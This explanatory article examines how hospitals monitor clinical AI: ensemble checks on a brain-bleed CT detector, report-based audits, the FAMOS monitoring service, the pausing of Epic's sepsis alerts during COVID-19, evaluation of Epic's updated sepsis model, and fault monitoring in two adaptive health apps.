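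The monitor gives a "no bleed" result a red rating only if all five models flag a bleed. If four do, the rating stays yellow. This limits false alarms but lets through many doubtful negatives. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, based on the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. They don't describe using a separate set of scans for this step, so the thresholds may work better on the test scans than on new ones.

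### Right and wrong answers on 2,919 scans

The test used 2,919 past head CT studies from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The primary model, an FDA-cleared commercial detector, was right on 2,327 studies. All five other models agreed with it on 1,479 of these, and at least one disagreed on the other 848. The detector was wrong on 592 studies. At least one model disagreed with it on 454 of these, and all five made the same mistake on the other 138.

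Stanford Medicine's summary of the study, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, describes these joint failures as a small minority, 4% of cases. That percentage is out of all scans, the large majority of which the detector got right. A radiologist relying on the monitor needs to know how often it fails when the detector is wrong. The monitor gave its most reassuring rating to 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or about 23%.

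Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds (40%) and reported 60 that were not there. All five models agreed with it on 117 of the missed bleeds and 21 of the false positives.

A green rating still more than halves the risk that a "no bleed" answer is wrong. In the test, 26% of all "no bleed" answers were wrong, compared with 12% of those with full agreement. Both figures are high because 45% of the patients had a bleed. If 5% had one, as in many outpatient clinics, about 2.2% of all "no bleed" answers would be wrong, compared with about 0.9% of those with full agreement.

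### Why the models miss the same bleeds

If the models' mistakes were unrelated and each of the five missed 40% of bleeds, as the detector did, all five would miss a given bleed only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). In the test, 22% of the bleeds the detector missed were also missed by all five.

Some scans are hard for any model, because a small bleed changes few pixels and calcium deposits or tumours can look like blood. Fang and colleagues studied 281 scans in more detail and found that, in those with a bleed, bleed volume was the main predictor of full agreement. The four detectors in the Seoul comparison also did worse on small bleeds, missing between 17% and 35% of them but no large ones, although only 52 patients had a bleed. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025), a much larger audit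 at Emory University, found that a commercial detector caught 75% of small bleeds and 96% of those over 10 mm.

Software engineers found a similar pattern in 1986, in an experiment described in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). They ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated, because developing programs separately doesn't make particular inputs less difficult.

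Shared training adds to the problem. The five Stanford models learned from the same scans and labels, and all started from networks already trained to classify the same collection of everyday photographs. If the people who labelled the head scans missed some faint bleeds, all five models learned from those mistakes. The commercial detector may have learned from the same scans too, but its maker has not disclosed the training data.

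Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how much shared failures reduce the value of extra models. Their models outlined structures such as polyps and brain tumours, and they counted a failure when the outline matched the correct one poorly. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent models is

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1) × *ρ*).

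With a correlation of 0.5, four models count as 1.6 independent models and five count as 1.7, so the fifth adds almost nothing. Across five outlining tasks, groups of four models built on different pretrained networks had average effective sizes of 1.56 to 2.92. These numbers may not apply to detecting brain bleeds, which is a different kind of task. But the Stanford monitor also improved as the researchers increased the number of models from one to four, and one of their two main measures levelled off at five.

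More varied models might help. Choi and colleagues found that models from the same design family tended to succeed and fail on the same cases more often than models from different families, and the Stanford monitor uses models from only two families. Fang and colleagues suggest training on artificial scans with faint bleeds and features that mimic blood.

Buying a second commercial product may not solve the problem either. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven general-purpose AI systems on difficult patient cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray. The paper concludes that asking another vendor in such cases "is not really a second opinion".

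Before relying on a monitor, a hospital can measure how often it errs on the same cases as the model it checks. Amoei and colleagues propose this kind of audit for clinicians and language models, and the same calculation works for two image models. In their invented example, one reader errs on 9.5% of cases and the other on 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both readers would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). If both are wrong on 1.5%, the second reader is a weaker safeguard than you would expect from its accuracy alone. At those error rates, an audit of 1,000 cases is usually too small to show that two readers' errors are unrelated, even when they are.

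### Gains and false alarms at three prevalences

Fang and colleagues resampled their data to imitate prevalences (the share of scanned patients who have the condition) of 30%, 15% and 5%. They counted only red ratings as warnings and assumed that a radiologist would correct every error with a red rating. The gains below are relative to the detector's original accuracy on answers of the same type.

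| Prevalence | Gain, "bleed" answers | False alarms, "bleed" answers | Gain, "no bleed" answers | False alarms, "no bleed" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. The published results that Carey and Stanford Medicine report match them. Carey gives the largest gain as 38.57%, with false alarms below 1% for "bleed" answers at every prevalence. The two versions differ in emphasis on training data. In the preprint, the benefit levels off after about 10,000 scans, while Carey reports near-optimal performance with 4,592, a quarter of the full set.

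The 38% gain looks large because it is measured against a small number of right answers. At 5% prevalence, the detector gives about 65 "bleed" answers per 1,000 scans, and only about 30 of them are right. Correcting 11 of the wrong ones raises the number of right answers by 38%. The 0.14% false-alarm rate seems to be a share of all scans, since only that denominator fits the test counts at all three prevalences. Comparing the two percentages directly therefore makes the monitor look better than it is.

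Converting the percentages to numbers of scans puts gains and false alarms on the same scale. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives by the detector | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| False positives with a red rating | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Correct "bleed" answers with a red rating | 9 | 4–5 | 1 |
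| Missed bleeds | 121 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed bleeds with a red rating | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Correct "no bleed" answers with a red rating | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The monitor works best on positive answers where bleeds are rare, because most of the detector's positives are then wrong. On negative answers it works best where bleeds are common. Where they are rare, few negatives are wrong, so more of the monitor's alarms are false, as with any monitor when errors are uncommon. At 15% prevalence, slightly less than half of the red ratings on negatives are right, and at 5% only about one in five is right.

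At every prevalence, only about 19% of missed bleeds and 32% of false positives get a red rating. At those rates, about one in five of the detector's errors in the original test would have triggered a warning. Nearly one in four would have been rated green, and the rest, more than half, yellow. The models often disagreed to some degree when the detector was wrong, but under these thresholds the disagreement usually did not trigger a warning.

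Fang and colleagues link the 30% prevalence setting to emergency departments, and Stanford Medicine accordingly reports a net gain on negative answers there. However, the study's methods section gives Stanford's prevalence as 6.52% for emergency patients, 9.09% for outpatients and 34.77% for inpatients. Stanford's emergency scans are therefore closest to the 5% setting, where red ratings on negative answers are mostly false alarms. A hospital should set its thresholds from its own prevalence in each department.

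### Limits of the test

The test was retrospective, and no radiologist saw a warning. Radiologists might not correct every error rated red, especially when the scan shows a faint bleed that six models struggled to classify. They would also have caught some errors without the monitor, since they read every scan. The detector's accuracy gains therefore depend on a perfect reviewer and do not show how many patients would receive a better diagnosis.

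A tool that performs well on past data can fail to help radiologists in practice. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports on a prospective study of an Aidoc haemorrhage detector on almost 10,000 head scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Radiologists were less accurate when they used the tool, and reports on scans with bleeds took longer. The study tested a detector without a monitor, but it shows why the Stanford monitor needs a trial with radiologists.

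The detector in the Stanford test also found only about 60% of bleeds. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, an analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled figure of 94.5%, though the Stanford scans may have included more difficult bleeds. With a more accurate detector, a larger share of the monitor's warnings would be false alarms. However, Fang and colleagues found similar results with an open-source detector that was better at finding bleeds but raised more false positives.

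Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance also varied by gender, age and race. They suspect that the training data included too few patients from some groups or differed from the test data. A monitor with this weakness could give radiologists the most misleading reassurance about patients for whom the detector already works poorly, so a hospital should count, for each group, the cases in which both fail.

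Each new task needs its own labelled training data. To monitor a fracture detector, a hospital must first obtain thousands of X-rays with reliable labels, or perhaps only hundreds, judging by the results for bleeds. At 5% prevalence, the best Stanford results came from smaller models trained on only 918 scans. Fang and colleagues think the large models had adapted too closely to the training set, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. The licence on those scans also forbids commercial use, so a company could not simply sell the same monitor.

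### Checking the detector against the radiologist's report

Some hospitals compare the detector's answer with the radiologist's report. This needs no second image model, and it can reveal errors that all six models in the Stanford system would share, provided the radiologist noticed the bleed. It cannot warn the radiologist during the reading, because the report hasn't been written yet.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, called RADAR, in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. They considered using several image models but judged the cost prohibitive. Instead, a program collects new head CT reports once a day and passes each report's conclusion to eight language models, which classify it as describing an acute bleed or not. If at least four find a bleed, the system counts the scan as positive and compares this with the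 output of Viz.ai's commercial detector. The researchers ran RADAR on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals and added GPT-4o as a ninth model for comparison.

The reports were an unreliable standard for judging the detector. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of them, mainly those that conflicted with the detector, and found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For example, a conclusion such as "no change" can't be classified without the previous report. The language models also often mistook blood under the scalp for blood inside the skull. These mistakes changed how accurate the detector appeared. Depending on which language models read the reports, it seemed to find 46% to 53% of bleeds, and 59% to 74% of its positive results seemed right. The detector and the scans were the same throughout, so a hospital that switched language models could wrongly conclude that its detector had changed.

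The radiologists had also seen the detector's output before they wrote their reports. If they accepted a wrong output, the report would repeat the mistake and comparing the two would show no error. The same happens when the detector and the radiologist independently miss a faint bleed. Such errors can be found only by reading the images again or from what later happens to the patient.

A large audit can still find patterns that no single case reveals. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) applied a language model to reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices that used Aidoc's detector. The odds of a false positive were about seven times higher on Philips scanners than on others, and nearly four times higher on scans with image artifacts. A hospital could use this result to decide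 which scanners to check.

The audit's size can mislead, though, because radiologists verified only 200 of the cases. According to Flanders and colleagues, these were a random sample of the 13,569 scans the detector had marked as positive. The sample therefore provides good evidence about false positives but almost no evidence about bleeds the detector missed, and 200 cases allow only a rough estimate of the effect of any one scanner brand.

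In the Emory audit, which examined missed bleeds directly, Chavoshi and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the presence, type and size of bleeds from reports, after testing its answers against radiologists' labels. Across 48,208 scans, the detector found 81.5% of bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the data behind its FDA clearance. It did worst on older bleeds, finding only 67% of chronic ones. Radiologists can use such an audit to learn which kinds of bleed to look for themselves.

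### Monitoring without a correct answer

FAMOS, short for federated artificial intelligence monitoring service, tracks the images going into an AI, how often the AI reports each finding, and how often readers accept its answers. FAMOS does not use extra diagnostic models or radiologists' reports to judge the AI's outputs. It is "federated" because each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated its use with past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products at two National Health Service trusts in the UK.

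At the first trust, the input check marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. The researchers had set the threshold to mark roughly the most unusual tenth of images, so the count means little. Of the marked images, 90% had a real quality problem, most often a poorly positioned patient. Staff could repeat such an X-ray before anyone relied on the AI's answer.

FAMOS monitors the outputs by comparing each answer with what the patient's age and sex would predict. It then charts a running total of the evidence that the odds of a finding have doubled or halved. Most findings stayed stable, but there were four signals, including one for a product that reported more masses in the centre of the chest than expected. Some of the four may be due to chance, because each chart had about a 5% chance of a false signal and the researchers ran many charts without adjusting for this.

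Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the AI's answers on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed flat at the first trust, but at the second the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to about 83% over the ten sessions. Readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned correctly when the AI was reliable. Luis and colleagues note that they cannot separate these explanations because they did not check whether the readers or the AI were right. No individual reader's change crossed the control limits.

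FAMOS can therefore detect a badly adjusted scanner, a sudden change in how often the AI reports a finding, or readers who begin to accept nearly everything. It can't detect a product that has missed the same proportion of small abnormalities since installation, because nothing changes. In the simulation, the researchers lost the input and output results for the second trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract the records too late.

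## Sepsis alerts that a hospital switched off in the pandemic

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that a sepsis model was alerting them too often, and the hospital paused the alerts. The nurses were the runtime monitor, since a sudden rise in an AI system's outputs is easy to notice when each one interrupts a nurse. The fallback was ordinary care, in which staff look for sepsis themselves using vital signs, blood tests and their own judgement.

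### From the first COVID-19 patient to the pause

Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from Michigan's medical centre, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's threshold was 6, so even if the scores were exactly right, most patients scoring just above it would not develop sepsis within six hours.

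The model performed poorly before the pandemic. In a validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its positive results were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that it alerted on 18% of all hospitalisations. The data came from Michigan patients in 2018 and 2019, although Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* links the results to COVID-19.

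Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The clinical AI committee made the decision. Singh told Piatek that nurses had described alerts rising to levels that "felt untenable". Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame dataset shift in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-signed. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised spurious alerts.

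Nurses could detect this failure because it made more work for them. They would have had much more trouble noticing a model that gradually stopped alerting on patients with sepsis.

### Alert counts in 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues checked whether alerts had increased, using scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

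| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The increase was fairly consistent in large hospitals and more varied in small ones. Michigan's pause coincided with the increase in alerts.

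Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients and explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients), but it reached 21%. Cancelling operations also can't add alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from sicker patients, a model that scored patients too high, or both.

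### A worse model or sicker patients

The 2021 letter treats the alerts as spurious. Four months later, Wong and colleagues, again including Singh, were more cautious because they had not measured the model's accuracy. They noted that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

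Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, which is treated urgently with antibiotics, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. Staff also had limited time to respond to alerts. The pause may therefore have been reasonable whether the model had degraded or was correctly flagging sicker patients. A degraded model would need retraining or recalibration, while correct alerts would call for more staff or a different response.

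A hospital could tell the explanations apart only if it knew which patients with alerts developed sepsis. If 12% of the 953 earlier alerts were correct, as in the validation, the model correctly flagged about 114 patients a day. If it worked equally well on the later patients, at least 12% of the 1,363 later alerts, or about 164, should have been correct. If all the extra alerts were false, the number of correct alerts would have stayed at about 114, and their share would have fallen to about 8%.

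Comparing patients with similar scores would be a better test. Suppose 10% of patients who scored between 10 and 15 developed sepsis before the pandemic. If 10% of patients with those scores still did in April 2020, the model's risk estimates were still accurate and the hospital had more high-risk patients. If only 5% did, the model was overestimating the risk. A hospital should make this comparison separately for patients with and without COVID-19, and count the sepsis cases that had no alert.

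The definition of sepsis also has to stay the same. Researchers often identify cases from records that show failing organs, a culture order and antibiotics. If doctors gave antibiotics to many COVID-19 patients as a precaution, the recorded number of sepsis cases would rise even without more bacterial infections. Doctors would therefore need to review a sample of charts. They would also have to account for treatment that changes the outcome used to judge the model, which Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) examine in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

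The pandemic did not affect every sepsis model this way. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for two German hospitals and tested them on later records. At a heart and diabetes centre, the alert rate stayed between 12% and 13% from 2019 to 2021. At a community hospital, it rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, but the rise began before the pandemic. The researchers think fuller patient records probably caused the increase. Yearly figures could still hide a brief surge in spring 2020 like the one the US nurses experienced.

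Like the intensive-care model that Kopanitsa studied, the community hospital's model ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Monitoring only how well it ranked patients would therefore have missed the 45% rise in its alert rate.

### Slow decline in intensive care

Dataset shift can also build up over years. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later years. The models used data available four hours after admission to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, or sepsis within seven days. Performance declined most for sepsis.

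To show what the decline meant in practice, Guo and colleagues estimated the results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model gives a warning when the predicted risk is above 10%.

| Training data | Test patients | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms among the other 89 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 | 22% |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
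| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 | 22% |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 | 23% |

The old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Staff are unlikely to notice a change of that size spread over several years, especially when many of them have changed jobs. Complaints from nurses are therefore a poor way to detect gradual decline. A hospital needs to compare predictions with outcomes regularly, even if nobody has complained.

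Training on data up to 2016 reduced missed cases to three, but the model still raised more false alarms than the old model had on its original patients. Guo and colleagues also tested specialised training methods meant to keep a model accurate as data change, but these did no better overall than ordinary training on data from the same years. The model trained on 2017–2019 data had the fewest false alarms, but a hospital could not have had those data in advance.

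### Version 2 and the scores it withholds

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems after each had tuned the model and put it into use.

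The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged at each threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
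|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the score was withheld | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied so much between sites that one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

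False alarms also remain common. Michigan's figures imply that the 60% threshold would flag about 6,100 visits in the four months of data, or roughly 51 a day. About seven of those 51 patients would develop sepsis. This counts each visit once, however many times the score crosses the threshold.

The last row of the table reflects Epic's recommendation to withhold scores during a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is available. Epic found that scores varied too much in that hour without one. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count.

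At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the 70% of sepsis cases that remained after this exclusion, or about 42% of all cases. At Emory the same calculation gives 54%. The excluded patients were septic when they arrived or soon after, so the model had little time to help them, and emergency staff may have recognised many of them without it. Still, some of the patients who need treatment soonest have no score.

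Withholding an unreliable score is sensible as long as staff know it is missing. Staff could mistake a blank field for a low risk, so the screen should state that the model has not yet assessed the patient. Hospitals can also shorten the wait for a score by doing blood counts sooner, although Wong, Currey and colleagues note that laboratory access and workload limit how quickly some can do this.

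### Why the AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The model ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores, and the hospitals had not tuned it. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers judged each hospitalisation once and 0.62 when they judged predictions throughout the stay.

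For the patient-level figure, the researchers took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This method ignores false alerts that sepsis patients had more than eight hours before sepsis began. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to receive a high score by chance.

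For the prediction-level figure, the researchers checked every patient each hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. To do well on this test, a model has to identify both which patients are at risk and when they are about to become septic.

If the alert threshold is 25 and a patient's score rises to 30 at hour 10 and stays there until sepsis begins at hour 60, the patient-level analysis counts one success. The prediction-level analysis counts 50 hourly alerts. The first 42 are false because sepsis is more than eight hours away, and the last eight are correct.

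The number of false alerts differed in the same way. With a threshold of 25, there were about six false alerts for every true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level. Staff might tolerate the patient-level rate, but the prediction-level rate is closer to what they would face if every high score produced an alert.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also calculated prediction-level AUCs and got higher values, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Under that method, a model that scores patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, does not raise its AUC by doing so. Two hospitals can therefore report different prediction-level AUCs for the same model partly because they chose different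 time windows or averaging methods.

The choice of measure also affects how hospitals try to reduce alert fatigue, which is when staff disregard alerts because there are too many. A common remedy is to mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting strategies, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, which can mute a correct alert just before sepsis begins.

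Muting is safer if the first alert leads to a lasting response, such as extra observations for the rest of the day. If a nurse dismisses it, staff may get no further warning about the patient until the mute ends. A hospital should test its muting rule on its own past data before using it, because it can learn little about this risk from results for the unmuted model.

### Who can pause and restart the model

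A standing committee at Michigan had the authority to stop the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up such committees and make it easy for clinicians to report problems. They also want the committee to tell clinicians how it responded to their reports. Staff who get no answer are likely to stop reporting, and the hospital then loses its means of monitoring the alerts.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed structure at the University of Wisconsin's health system. A central committee oversees all clinical AI, and a subcommittee of clinicians, data scientists and other specialists monitors each application. By 2022, the health system had retired two models because it no longer needed them. One had predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers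 could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary when the department raised its regular staffing. Liao and colleagues distinguish retiring a model from removing it because of errors, so these examples do not show how quickly the health system would stop a faulty one.

Recent advice from the Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and a plan to pause, then recalibrate, then retire a failing model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, also recent, calls for a named clinical owner and an oversight body too. It makes the hospital responsible for local oversight even when a vendor supplies the model.

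Thresholds are less settled. The cardiovascular paper suggests choosing monitoring criteria in advance, including an increase in false positives, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. Neither gives a number that a hospital could use for sepsis alerts. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, has published a template for testing sepsis models, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. It lists false alarms, missed cases and changes in how staff respond to alerts as things to monitor after installation, but the fields for how often to check each one and who should do it are blank.

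The counts from the 24 hospitals show how a threshold might work. Before the pandemic, about 9% of patients had an alert each day. A rule that triggered a review at 13.5%, one and a half times the usual share, would have done so in the second week after the first case, when the share was 15%. A rule based on a 25% rise in total alerts would have triggered a review a week later, around the time Michigan paused its model, so the first rule would have given the committee up to a week's more notice than it had. These figures are pooled, however, and a single hospital's counts would vary more and cause more false reviews. Formal drift tests limit how often such chance variation triggers a signal.

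An alert count can justify a review or a temporary pause, but it can't show whether the model is wrong. Hospitals also need a way to act between committee meetings. One solution is to let a senior clinician on call pause the alerts immediately and require the committee to approve a restart.

The pathology paper recommends revalidating the model before a restart if its software or working conditions have changed. A hospital could do this by running the model silently, comparing its scores with later diagnoses and estimating how many alerts each threshold would produce. Those diagnoses take time, so the pause may need to last longer than the surge that caused it.

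Michigan later restarted its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues state that all four of their sites were using the original model for real-time alerts before switching to version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024. Neither the 2021 letter nor the alert-count study gives a date or criteria for the restart.

### What patients lose during a pause

Turning off a sepsis model harms patients only if its alerts were improving their care. At Michigan, pausing the original Epic model probably did little harm. The model had caught only a third of sepsis cases in the earlier validation and, according to Digital Health Insights, rarely found any that staff had not already noticed. The pause also freed time that nurses could spend with patients during the surge.

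A hospital would lose more by switching off a better model. In the 2026 validation, version 2's correct predictions of sepsis came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered tests or antibiotics that suggested they suspected it. During a pause, some of those patients might wait longer for treatment, but the study did not measure whether the earlier warnings saved lives.

The septic shock review cites a study of another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients. However, clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, and they may have responded faster when patients were easier to diagnose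 and treat. Because the study compared responses to alerts, it also does not show what would happen if a hospital turned the alerts off.

Hospitals often cannot measure for themselves whether sepsis alerts help. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) reports that, without significant investment, it is difficult to prove that early alerts change clinical decisions or the time to antibiotics. A hospital without that evidence has to weigh the known burden of false alarms against a benefit it hasn't measured. It could learn more by recording sepsis deaths and the time to antibiotics before, during and after any pause in the alerts, although a pandemic would affect those figures too.

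Relying on the alerts can also weaken the fallback. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. If staff have stopped screening for sepsis themselves because they expect the software to do it, pausing the alerts could leave patients worse off than before the hospital installed the model.

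## Two health apps whose algorithms keep learning

Epic's sepsis model stayed the same until the company released a new version or a hospital tuned it. Some health apps instead run algorithms that revise their own rules every day or week, using data from the people they are treating. A fault in such an app can cause a wrong decision immediately, and can cause more later if the algorithm learns from faulty data.

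The Oralytics app prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. MiWaves sends young adults prompts meant to help them use less cannabis. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how they monitored both apps during clinical trials.

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
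| Participants | 79 people from Los Angeles dental clinics | 122 people aged 18–25 across the US |
| Trial dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
| Time in the trial | 70 days each | 30 days each |
| Decisions about prompts | Two a day | Two a day |
| Main source of data | Toothbrush with sensors | Participants' own reports |
| Algorithm updates its rule | Weekly | Daily |

### How the rule for sending prompts changes

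Both apps use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, measures a result called the reward, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the reward. In these apps, the only actions are sending a prompt or not sending one. The rule in Oralytics uses the time of day, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received, and whether they opened the app the day before.

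The reward in Oralytics is the number of seconds of good brushing minus a penalty for over-prompting. One part of the penalty applies to people who already brush well and have had many recent prompts, and the other applies to anyone who has had too many. In MiWaves, the reward is how much the participant engages with the app.

The rule sets the probability of sending a prompt, and the software then decides by random draw. According to the Oralytics trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the probability rises when prompts seem to improve brushing and falls when they seem to have no effect or a negative one. Both apps keep the probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so even when the evidence strongly favours a prompt, the participant has at least a 20% chance of not receiving it.

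The algorithm in the Oralytics trial made only 140 decisions about each participant, too few to learn much about them individually, so it learned one rule from everyone's data. This speeds up learning, but one participant's corrupted records could change the prompts that everyone receives.

### Red, yellow and green faults

Trella and colleagues grade faults by severity. A red fault harms participants' experience or makes the data useless for research, and the team must fix it immediately. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions with its latest rule. It also triggers an immediate alert, but the repair is less urgent because a fallback is running. A green fault is a gap in the records that could mislead people who later analyse the data. A red fault that engineers have repaired but not yet documented stays open as a green one.

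Both teams treated too many or too few prompts as a red fault. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the exact limits. Oralytics flagged anyone who had received a prompt at every decision for seven days, or at none. MiWaves flagged anyone who had received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decisions over seven days. It applied the same limits to the share of active participants prompted at each decision, and it flagged any prompting probability outside 0.2 to 0.8.

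The yellow checks covered the flow of data. Oralytics had six broad checks, such as whether a request for toothbrush data succeeded and whether the reply was readable. MiWaves had more than 60, including separate codes for an invalid user ID, a missing answer about cannabis use and a failed update. The Oralytics team had little time before the trial began, and broad checks were quicker to build. However, their alerts gave little information about the cause of a problem, so developers had to investigate by hand.

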